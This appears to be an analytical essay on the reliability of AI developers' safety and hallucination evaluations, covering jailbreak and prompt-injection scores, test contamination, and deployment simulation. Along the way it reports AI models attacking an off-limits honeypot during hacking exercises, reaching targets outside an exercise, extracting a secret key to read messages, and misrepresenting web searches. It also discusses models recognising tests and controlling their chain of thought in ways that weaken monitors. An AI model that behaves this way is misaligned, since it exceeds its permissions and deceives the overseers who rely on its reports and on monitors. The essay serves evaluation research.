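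A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to give help it should refuse. Astra's lowest jailbreak score was on the cybersecurity prompts, where it refused 91.5%. Since half the prompts came from the held-out attacker, Astra must have refused at least 83% of those, even if it refused all the others. Its resistance therefore extends beyond the attackers it trained against. Separate scores for the two halves would show how much of that resistance carries over to the held-out attacker.

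The comparison with older models is less informative. Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts about severe biological risks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3%. OpenAI says it expected the older models to score low because the attackers had designed the prompts to break earlier models. A new model can look much better on such prompts partly because nobody selected them for its weaknesses. The adaptive attackers reduce this problem because they can adjust their approach to the model they are attacking.

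OpenAI does not say whether its internal tests of prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains malicious instructions, used held-out attackers. It used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train Astra against these attacks and to test it. The model's rate of resisting indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell by about 94%. The security company Gray Swan ran its own set of 1,810 attacks, allowing 15 attempts per scenario. Its estimated attack success rate was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra, a fall of about 69%, although the version of Astra that Gray Swan tested had extra safeguards switched on. The attacks and measures differ, so the smaller fall in Gray Swan's test doesn't prove that Astra overfitted to GPT-Red, but overfitting would produce a gap in this direction.

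The planted weakness, or honeypot, tests whether a model will cheat on a task it can't solve. ExploitGym is a set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into an assigned target and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises and hid a second flag in the surrounding test system, where it was easier to reach but off limits. It designed the test after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, a serious case of unauthorised actions by earlier models that involved difficult ExploitGym problems. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it and solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

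OpenAI did not build training tasks to imitate this test, so the result is evidence that penalties for cheating elsewhere carried over to a new situation. OpenAI points out that the test involves only two planted services, so a score of zero gives limited evidence about other tasks. A simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute supports this caution. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. The institute doesn't yet know how far Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation affected its behaviour.

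Using recent material protects against leaks more directly. ExploitBench is a public test in which a model tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that knowledge of past flaws inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from memory and used that. OpenAI built a second version with only flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, where Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time. Leaks probably explain only part of the difference, because the public version gives credit for partial progress and combines five attempts, while the figure for the new version counts only complete exploits. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, scored 81.7% and 43.4% on the public version and 5.5% and 0% on the new one, so the ranking stayed the same.

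### When a model recognises a test

A model may suspect that it is being tested even when the test is new to it. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It measures this in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI suggests treating tests where this reasoning appears much like contaminated tests, which the model saw during training. In both cases, the score may not reflect how the model would behave in ordinary use. For example, a model may leave a system alone because it suspects a decoy, even if it would attack a real system.

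Metagaming doesn't always change a model's behaviour, so OpenAI also counts cases where it seems to have done so in a way that undermines the result. Another model judges this by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement doesn't establish that metagaming caused the behaviour, and that a model may stop writing such reasoning down. The second limitation is serious for Astra, which can control what it writes in its chain of thought much better than its predecessor. When its chains of thought were about a thousand tokens long, Astra followed instructions about their style or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

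Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. It found mentions of being tested in 41.1% of the model's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had only three days for testing.

A model can also pick up clues about the answer. One of OpenAI's biology tests used a private, uncontaminated dataset and asked the model which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one was correct each time, but this was not in the instructions. Transcripts showed that some interim checkpoints had worked it out from a variable whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason. OpenAI therefore ran the test on unfinished versions of the model, but it doesn't state whether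 the scores affected any training decisions.

### Health and hallucination tests

A developer can also check whether gains on one test predict gains on others. OpenAI reports that improvements on HealthBench Professional, its test of health answers for clinicians, have been "much more predictive" of improvements on other held-out tests than improvements on older versions of HealthBench were. This is useful evidence because a gain that came from quirks of one test should not carry over to others. But OpenAI doesn't say how strong the relationship is, which held-out tests it used, or how often its researchers consult them. Unless that use is limited, as in Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, a held-out test can gradually become development data.

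Whether a model appears to have improved can depend on which version of a benchmark is used. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional but 3.8 points lower on the original HealthBench, where its answers were about 45% shorter. OpenAI attributes the drop to missing details, and notes that the new answers are shorter than those it used to calibrate its length adjustment. OpenAI had recommended HealthBench Professional before it published these results, so it is less likely to have chosen that version to suit them.

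OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept its hallucination test separate from training. It reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. It doesn't disclose whether it also trained Astra on flagged conversations, whether the same or a similar grader supplied rewards in training, or whether researchers used the scores to choose among checkpoints. Its later account of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna is no more specific on these points.

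This silence isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the test. But flagged errors make good training material, and OpenAI advises businesses to use reviewed failures for both testing and improvement. OpenAI could answer part of the question by reporting a separate error rate for conversations that users flagged after Astra finished training. Astra couldn't have been trained on those conversations, though it could still have been trained with the same grader.

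### Separate suites at open developers

The nonprofit research institute Ai2 is more systematic with its open models. For both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, it kept a suite of tests out of development and published those results alongside the development scores. If a new training recipe added eight points on the development tests for mathematics but only two on the unseen ones, readers would have reason to suspect that much of the larger gain was specific to the development tests. If both suites improved by about the same amount, readers could be more confident that the improvement was general.

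Unseen test suites have limits too. As with rebuilt benchmarks, a gap in scores may only mean that the unseen tests are harder, and public questions can still leak into training data. Once a team publishes results on its unseen suite, it also knows where the model is weak, so the suite is no longer fully unseen for the next model.

A company with private tests could publish separate results for development and held-out prompts without revealing the prompts. Readers would have to trust its account of how it used each set, but they would know what it was claiming.

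### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Even a test kept separate from training may predict ordinary use poorly if its prompts are unusually difficult. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that uses a representative sample of past conversations instead. OpenAI removes the last answer from each conversation, has the new model write a replacement, and grades it. The share of replacements with a given problem is the forecast for how often that problem will occur after release. OpenAI can later grade live conversations the same way to check the forecast.

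In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of disallowed content and misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the live rates, but used a method they had changed after the model's release. The other forecasts were retrospective. Overall, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, for example a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 when the true rate was 10.

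They compared the simulation with a kind of test that OpenAI often uses in its system cards, made up of prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. When the rate of a problem in live use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The prompts chosen for past failures predicted it in only 7 of 13, little better than chance. The sample is small and covers only disallowed content, but the result is a reason for caution about other claims based on such prompts. OpenAI's hallucination test also uses prompts on which earlier models failed, so a lower error rate there may not mean a similar change in everyday use.

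For GPT-5.4, the simulation was only about as accurate as a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many of the rates had hardly changed. Williams and colleagues also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", where a model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live systems. If the two had matched perfectly, their largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

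Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the live ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with about 99% to 100% of traditional tests.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they run commands and change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so another language model writes plausible responses to its commands. To make the responses realistic, Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to some services. They then showed a judge one real and one simulated session and asked which was real. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator worked without the extra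 information and 49.5% of the time when it worked with it, where guessing would give 50%. However, the researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judge, so they had been optimizing for this realism score.

For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each wrote a new final turn for every task, and a monitor checked those turns for misaligned behaviour. It flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would strongly object. One example was extracting a secret key from a running service and using it to read messages without permission. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, and if the flags were independent, the true reduction would probably be between about 30% and 70%.

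A judge mistook Astra's session for the real one in only 42.6% of pairs, which suggests the simulation was less realistic this time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so openly stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement.

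The monitor's dependence on the chain of thought may be a bigger problem. Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information there, so the monitor could have flagged fewer turns partly because it had less evidence. This should matter less for the most destructive actions, which a monitor can often detect without the model's reasoning. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' work differs from outside users' work, and treats the result mainly as evidence about risks inside the company.

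The method also replays only one turn at a time and can't reliably measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. People may use a more capable model for different tasks. Though the sample is representative, it may not be held out from training, because the ChatGPT conversations came from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. OpenAI has already used findings from simulations during model development and expects to do so more. The forecasts could then become another target to optimise for, but OpenAI could still compare them with live rates after release.

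Outsiders can't make that comparison without OpenAI's data, but they can run a rougher version of the simulation. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation's predictions were correct 63.9% of the time about which of two models would behave better.

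## How reported hallucination reductions are produced

OpenAI reported lower hallucination rates for several of its 2026 models, usually as a percentage reduction from an earlier model. The size of each reduction depends on which prompts OpenAI used, which older model it compared against, and how it counted errors. These choices changed between releases, and some of them can produce a large reduction without any improvement in the model's factual knowledge or fact-checking.

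### OpenAI's claims in 2026

The March and May figures below come from two OpenAI launch posts, *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026). In August, OpenAI published a launch post, *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and a system card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). The September results come from the GPT-6 Astra system card.

| Model | Prompts | Compared with | What OpenAI counted | Reported reduction |
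|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March) | High-stakes | "Prior models" | Hallucination rate | 26.8% with web search, 19.7% without |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March) | User-flagged | "Prior models" | Hallucination rate | 22.5% with web search, 9.6% without |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | High-stakes | GPT-5.3 Instant | Hallucinated claims | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | User-flagged | GPT-5.3 Instant | Inaccurate claims | 37.3% |
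| GPT-5.6 Sol (August, launch post) | High-stakes | GPT-5.5 Instant | Answers with at least one error | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August, launch post) | High-stakes | GPT-5.5 Instant | Answers with at least one error | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August, system card) | All three sets | GPT-5.5 Instant | "Factual error rates" | Roughly 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August, system card) | High-stakes | GPT-5.5 Instant | "Factual error rates" | Over 60% |
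| GPT-5.6 Luna (August, system card) | The other two sets | GPT-5.5 Instant | "Factual error rates" | Roughly 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | User-flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers with at least one error, and repeats of the flagged error | "Substantially fewer" errors |

High-stakes prompts are difficult medical, legal and financial questions. User-flagged prompts are past conversations in which someone reported a factual error. GPT-5.6 Luna is smaller than Sol and became the default model for free users. The March post doesn't name the "prior models", but its example conversations compare GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.2 Instant.

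OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later in September. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes training methods similar to Astra's and lists factuality among the advances the two models share with Astra. The safety document for their October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), reports hallucination tests only on user-flagged cases, as Astra's card did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* also has a section on factuality. On an outside test, GPT-6.1 Sol had a hallucination rate of 54%, compared with 60% for GPT-6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

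### What the prompts represent

Besides the high-stakes and user-flagged prompts, the August card uses a "factuality heavy" set, which OpenAI describes as representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts. A language model with web access grades the answers to all three sets, and OpenAI reports claim-level and response-level error rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the same prompt sets, type of grader and metrics.

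Both cards warn that error rates on these prompts don't represent error rates in ordinary use. Hard prompts are still a sensible choice for a test meant to guide research, because it takes a very large number of easy questions to distinguish two models that both answer 99% of them correctly.

A percentage reduction on hard prompts may not carry over to everyday use. Suppose 5% of users' prompts are as hard as the ones in the test, and a new model lowers the error rate on those from 40% to 16%, a 60% reduction. On the other 95%, the old and new models both make an error 2% of the time. Across all prompts, the error rate falls from 3.9% to 2.7%, a 31% reduction. The launch posts mention the type of prompt, but a reader who remembers only "68% fewer" could easily apply it to everything ChatGPT does.

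### Prompts that an earlier model got wrong

A more serious problem arises if the developer chose the prompts because the old model had failed on them. Suppose the old and new models are equally accurate: each gets 1,000 of 10,000 prompts wrong, and 500 of those prompts are the same for both. If the developer tests them on the 1,000 prompts that the old model got wrong, the old model makes 1,000 errors and the new one makes 500. The new model appears to make 50% fewer errors because the test leaves out the 500 prompts that only it got wrong. If the developer had instead used the 1,000 prompts that the new model got wrong, the old model would have appeared to make 50% fewer errors.

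The size of this bias depends on how many errors the models share. If the new model also errs on 900 of the 1,000 prompts, the false reduction is only 10%. The bias also shrinks if the developer reruns the old model on the same prompts, because language models often vary their answers. If the old model repeats its error on 700 of the 1,000 prompts and the new one errs on 500, the false reduction is 29%. OpenAI says in its cards that comparison values come from the latest versions of the older models, which suggests that it reruns them.

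There is no bias if the prompts come from a third model's failures and the two models being compared are equally likely to share them. For example, if OpenAI had collected all its flagged conversations before GPT-5.5 Instant existed, the prompts would not have been selected for that model's own failures. It could still be at a smaller disadvantage against GPT-5.6 Sol if it resembled the older models more closely than Sol does. If half the prompts came from GPT-5.5 Instant's failures and half from an older model's, the numbers in the first example would give a false reduction of 33%.

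OpenAI says only that the conversations in the user-flagged set came from users of its "prior models", which doesn't rule out this bias. The factuality-heavy set is much less exposed to it, because OpenAI chose those prompts to resemble a type of conversation. Choosing prompts by topic can make a test harder, but it doesn't favour the newer model the way choosing prompts the older model got wrong does. The high-stakes set falls somewhere between the two, because OpenAI calls its prompts "difficult" without explaining how it judged difficulty, and it may have checked which ones an existing model got wrong.

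Failure selection is unlikely to explain most of the reductions, although it could have contributed to them. If it were the main cause, the reductions should be largest on the user-flagged set, but they aren't in any of these releases. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant both improved more on high-stakes prompts. Luna's reduction on flagged conversations was about the same as on the factuality-heavy set, and Sol's was roughly 60% on all three sets. This argument would be weaker if OpenAI had also chosen the high-stakes prompts by looking at earlier failures.

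For Astra, OpenAI also measured whether the new model repeats the particular error that the user flagged. The grader is checking for a known error, so it is less likely to miss it, and a model gains less by leaving out unrelated details. But this measure is more vulnerable to failure selection. A model that once gave the wrong year for a treaty is more likely to give that year again than another model that gets just as many dates wrong overall. OpenAI found that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to repeat flagged errors. Readers would need to know how many of the flagged answers came from Sol to judge how much of that difference to discount.

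A developer can avoid the problem by testing both models on their combined failures. In the first example, that would give 1,500 prompts, with each model wrong on 1,000 of them. A new model has no user-flagged failures before its release, but the developer could run the combined test a few months after release.

### Shorter answers

The 68% and 62% figures for August are based on the share of answers with at least one error, which falls when answers get shorter. For example, if 5% of claims are wrong at random, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 10 lowers its chance of containing an error from 64% to 40%.

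OpenAI set out to make GPT-5.6 Sol's answers shorter. In the launch post, it promises "more focused answers" and gives the example of a question about cycling to the beach in San Francisco without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant's first reply covers rain, wind, temperature, mist and an official warning about dangerous surf in about 175 words. Sol's reply covers only rain and wind, in about 70 words. By a rough count, the older answer contains about eight facts that a grader could check, and the newer one about four. Sol's answer is probably better for most people who asked that question, but it leaves out the surf warning, and a test that counts only errors would not penalise that omission.

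OpenAI chose this single example to show the difference in style, so it may not be typical. The August card gives better evidence because it includes average answer lengths for the company's health tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,922 characters | 1,514 characters | −21% |
| HealthBench Hard | 1,794 | 1,450 | −19% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 1,919 | 1,511 | −21% |
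| HealthBench Professional | 2,775 | 2,894 | +4% |

If the same pattern held for high-stakes prompts, length alone could not explain a 68% reduction. When errors are random and the error rate per claim is constant, the share of answers with an error never falls by a larger percentage than the number of claims does. For length alone to explain the reduction, Sol would need to make at least 68% fewer claims per answer. In the example with 20 claims and a 5% error rate, it would need to make fewer than five.

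Shorter answers could still account for part of the reduction. Suppose the card's "roughly 60%" for Sol is the reduction in the share of claims that are wrong. If answers stayed the same length, the share of answers with an error would fall by less than 60%, because some answers would lose one error but still contain another. For that share to fall by 68%, answers must also have become shorter, or the remaining errors must have become more concentrated in a few answers. If errors are rare, about 20% fewer claims per answer would be enough, since 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the old model had an error in 64% of its answers, as in the example, the number of claims per answer would have to fall by more than 40%. However, the card refers only to "factual error rates" in general. Its "over 60%" for Luna on high-stakes prompts is close to the 62% in the launch post, so both figures may refer to answers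 with at least one error.

The May figures are less exposed to this problem because they concern individual claims. But OpenAI writes that GPT-5.5 Instant "produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims", which could mean a smaller share of wrong claims or a smaller number of them. Shorter answers would reduce the number even if the share stayed the same. OpenAI's post also describes the new model's answers as tighter, but on all four health tests they were 6% to 21% longer than GPT-5.3 Instant's. Shorter answers therefore probably don't explain much of the reduction, unless GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to high-stakes questions did get shorter.

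A model can lower even the share of its claims that are wrong by leaving out the riskier ones. Suppose an answer has ten safe claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and ten risky ones, each with a 9% chance. On average, 5% of the claims are wrong, and 65% of such answers contain an error. If the model drops the ten risky claims, the claim-level error rate falls to 1% and the response-level rate to about 10%. Both measures improve by at least 80%, although the model is no more likely to get any given claim right. A fall in both measures therefore rules out shortening that drops safe and risky claims alike as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out selective omission.

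The health tests give some reason to doubt that Sol mainly left things out. Its answers became about a fifth shorter, but its score before length adjustment rose from 50.9 to 52.1 on HealthBench and from 21.3 to 27.1 on HealthBench Hard. HealthBench tends to favour longer answers, and a model that had simply dropped useful but risky details should have lost points. These results cover only health, and legal and financial answers may have changed differently.

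### How OpenAI adjusts its health scores

OpenAI set the length adjustment for these health tests by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line to the change in score with answer length. The adjustment subtracts 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. OpenAI notes in the Astra card that the prompts do not mention the penalty.

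Adjusting scores for answer length can contribute as much to a reported gain as the change in the model. Sol's adjusted HealthBench score was 3.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant's, with 1.2 points from a higher raw score and 2.4 from the credit for shorter answers. OpenAI publishes the adjusted score, the raw score and the average length together, so readers can see this breakdown.

OpenAI describes no such correction for its hallucination tests, which favour short answers rather than long ones. The same method should work there. OpenAI could run each model at several verbosity settings and compare error rates at the same length. A simpler option would be to publish the average number of claims per answer, since the grader already has to identify the claims to calculate the share that are wrong.

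### More searching, more thinking or fewer answers

A model can also make fewer errors because it looks things up more often. Suppose a model gets 20% of answers wrong when it relies on memory and 5% when it searches the web. If the old version searches on 30% of prompts, it gets 15.5% wrong overall. If the new version is identical except that it searches on 80% of prompts, it gets 8% wrong, which is 48% fewer errors. This would help people using ChatGPT with search, but not a company that uses the model without web access.

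OpenAI's descriptions suggest that better use of search explains part of the reductions. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at deciding when to search, and that Sol makes fewer mistakes "by better using the sources it finds". For GPT-5.3 Instant, it published separate results with and without web search. The reduction was 22.5% with search and 9.6% without it on flagged conversations, and 26.8% and 19.7% on high-stakes prompts, which means the model improved somewhat even without search. The later announcements in the table give one figure for each model and set of prompts, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on search.

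Longer reasoning before answering could have a similar effect. According to the August card, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations, such as those for disallowed content and mental health, at each model's lowest reasoning setting in ChatGPT. If the hallucination tests were run the same way, extra reasoning time is unlikely to explain Sol's gain. Astra's advantage over Sol was especially large at very low reasoning settings, so a single percentage would not describe the difference at every setting.

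A model can also lower its error rate by declining to answer. In medicine and law, it can do this without an obvious refusal by making a few general remarks and recommending a doctor or lawyer, which leaves the grader with little to check.

The August card doesn't give an abstention rate, so readers can't rule this out directly. Some indirect evidence is against it. Sol and Luna both improved on HealthBench, where an answer that avoids the question would usually score badly. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.3 Instant refuses fewer questions unnecessarily than its predecessor, and reports a similar change for Astra. But those statements mainly concern safety refusals. A model could become more willing to discuss archery or chemistry and still say "I'm not sure" more often about a date.

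### Errors that the grader misses

The grader's mistakes could distort these comparisons most if the developer trained the new model with that grader or another with the same weaknesses.

Suppose an old model makes 100 errors in 1,000 claims. The grader finds 80 of them and misses 20, perhaps because they are invented details that no web page contradicts. The developer then rewards the new model for answers that the grader accepts, and the number of errors the grader finds falls from 80 to 24, a measured reduction of 70%. If the number of missed errors stays at 20, the total falls from 100 to 44, a true reduction of 56%. But if training has taught the model to make vague or obscure claims that are hard to check, the number of missed errors might rise to 60. The total would then be 84, a true reduction of only 16%, while the measured reduction would still be 70%.

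Web access prevents some of these mistakes but can create others. For example, an outdated summary of a law may still be the first search result. If the model and the grader both search the web, the model may take a wrong answer from that page and the grader may use the same page to mark it correct. A model that searches more often could then improve its score partly by using the same sources as the grader.

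Other grader errors make an improvement look smaller. Suppose a new model lowers the actual share of false claims from 8% to 3.2%, a 60% reduction. If the grader catches every false claim but also marks 3% of true claims as false, the measured rates are 10.8% and 6.1%, a reduction of only 43%. An imperfect grader makes the improvement look larger when the new model has become better at avoiding errors the grader can detect than at avoiding errors in general.

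Readers can't rule out shared blind spots because OpenAI doesn't disclose whether a related grader supplied rewards in training. The May and August cards also don't report how often the grader agrees with human experts on these prompts. These omissions don't show that OpenAI trained on the tests or used their grader as a reward, since training on other factual questions with other checking methods could produce the same results. Specialists could test for shared blind spots by checking a random sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them. If they also found about 60% fewer errors, shared blind spots would be much less of a concern.

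### Why the percentages can't be multiplied

OpenAI's reported reductions in hallucinations on high-stakes prompts, of 26.8%, 52.5% and 68%, can't be combined into a total reduction, partly because they measure different things. The May figure counts wrong claims, the August figure counts answers with at least one wrong claim, and the March post refers only to "hallucination rates". Multiplying the shares of errors left after each reduction (0.732 × 0.475 × 0.32) gives about 11%, but this doesn't show that OpenAI removed 89% of hallucinations between March and August.

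The model tested in one comparison may also differ from the baseline in the next, even when both have the same name. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June, and the August card names that update as the baseline for its tests of disallowed content. If the card's hallucination tests used the same baseline, they didn't use quite the same model as the earlier comparison. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" also covers two models, one from July and one from August. Sol scored 54.0 on HealthBench Professional in the August card but 60.5 in the Astra card. The gap may come from different versions or different reasoning settings, so readers can't assume that the Sol in Astra's hallucination comparison is the one that made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant.

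The prompts may also have changed. In its discussion of disallowed content, OpenAI warns that graders and datasets change over time and that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. Suppose OpenAI rebuilt its set of user-flagged conversations before each release, using only the latest model's flagged errors. With the numbers from the first example, each new model would appear to make 50% fewer errors than the last, even if all the models were equally accurate. Over three releases, the apparent reductions would compound to 87.5%. OpenAI hasn't said that it updates the set this way, and the smaller reductions in March and May suggest that any such effect was limited.

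OpenAI's health results are easier to follow over time. When the company changed its HealthBench software in May, it recalculated earlier models' scores, and the August card repeats the May scores for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. Readers can therefore compare the length-adjusted scores of the three models, which rose from 49.6 to 51.4 to 55.0. A similar table for hallucination would need the same prompts, grader and metric for every model.

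### How much improvement is left

There is a good case that much of Sol's gain is real. OpenAI found statistically significant reductions of about the same size on three sets chosen in different ways. Failure selection may have inflated the reduction on the flagged conversations, but it can't easily explain the result on the factuality-heavy set. The reduction is also much larger than a 20% cut in length could produce.

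A rough calculation shows how far these two effects might lower the estimate. If "roughly 60%" refers to answers with at least one error, errors are rare, and Sol makes 20% fewer claims per answer, then dividing the remaining 40% of errors by 0.8 gives 50%. The error rate per claim would then have fallen by about half on the factuality-heavy prompts. For flagged conversations, if failure selection alone would have produced a 29% reduction, as in the example where the old model repeats 70% of its errors, dividing that 50% by 0.71 gives about 70%, or a true reduction of about 30%. These inputs are guesses, and the calculation doesn't allow for selective omission or a flawed grader. But the adjustments would have to be much larger to remove Sol's gain.

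The evidence that Luna improved is weaker outside the high-stakes prompts. Its answers on HealthBench were 18% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's, and its error rates on the other two sets fell by roughly 30%. Under the same assumptions, shorter answers could explain more than half of that reduction, and the error rate per claim would have fallen by only about 14%.

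## What outside tests of the same models find

Several organisations test OpenAI's models for factual errors with their own questions and graders. Their results are a useful check on the company's claims, because OpenAI can't choose the prompts or decide how to count mistakes. But these tests also differ from OpenAI's in many other ways. For example, one prominent test uses "hallucination rate" to mean something quite different from the error rates in OpenAI's system cards.

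### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

That test is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous ones, and tried them on models from several leading companies to make sure they were hard. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number. Models work without web search or other tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

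A grading model compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). With these letters standing for the number of answers in each group, the hallucination rate is *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*). It leaves out questions the model got right, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*). A wrong answer cancels out a right one, and an abstention counts as zero.

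The table compares two hypothetical models on 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 34 | 15 |
| Abstained | 6 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 34/40 = 85% | 15/55 = 27% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 34% | 15% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions answered | 34/94 = 36% | 15/60 = 25% |
| Omniscience Index | 26 | 30 |

Model A's hallucination rate is three times Model B's, but Model A gives only a little over twice as many wrong answers. It gets most questions right, though a reader might take its 85% hallucination rate to mean that it is usually wrong.

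A model's hallucination rate can even rise when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%. If it then learns the answers to 15 of the questions it used to abstain on, it gets 55 right, still gets 40 wrong and abstains on 5, so its rate rises to 40 out of 45, or 89%.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge either. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that declined every question would have had an index of 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. In the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest hallucination rates are 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, and 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest index (67) and the highest accuracy (79%). These two figures imply that it gets about 12% of the questions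 wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57% (12/21), meaning that when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not.

Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it for that reason alone, so its figures can't be compared with the earlier ones below.

### The disagreement over GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that it had the highest accuracy of any model at the time on AA-Omniscience, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate for GPT-5.5 is based on almost 2,600 questions, so its standard error is below one percentage point and chance can't explain the gap.

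A user called silvertaza raised the two rates in *GPT-5.5*, the release-day thread on Hacker News. A commenter who appeared to work at OpenAI responded to criticism of the result. They wrote that the models had improved substantially from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and again to GPT-5.5, on the company's internal test, which was built from anonymised ChatGPT prompts that had previously caused hallucinations. They also praised Anthropic's result but gave several reasons not to rely too much on AA-Omniscience.

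One objection to the test was that it doesn't allow web search, which OpenAI trains its models to use. This is a good point about ChatGPT, where search is available, but a model also has to notice when it needs to look something up. Jackson and colleagues argue that models with a poor sense of what they know may search unnecessarily and fail to search when they need to.

The commenter also noted that the test gives no credit for hedging, such as offering an answer while admitting doubt. The grading rules support this, since a response counts as "not attempted" only if it gives no answer. Both count equally toward the hallucination rate, although a wrong guess with a clear warning is less harmful than a confident one. However, the models were told to abstain unless they were confident, and GPT-5.5 still answered at least 94% of the questions.

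A related objection was that models score better if they ask clarifying questions. A request for more context counts as an abstention, so this habit could raise a model's score without making the model more honest about what it doesn't know. But it is unlikely to explain much of a 50-point gap, because the question writers tried to remove ambiguity. Reading a sample of the transcripts would show how much it contributed.

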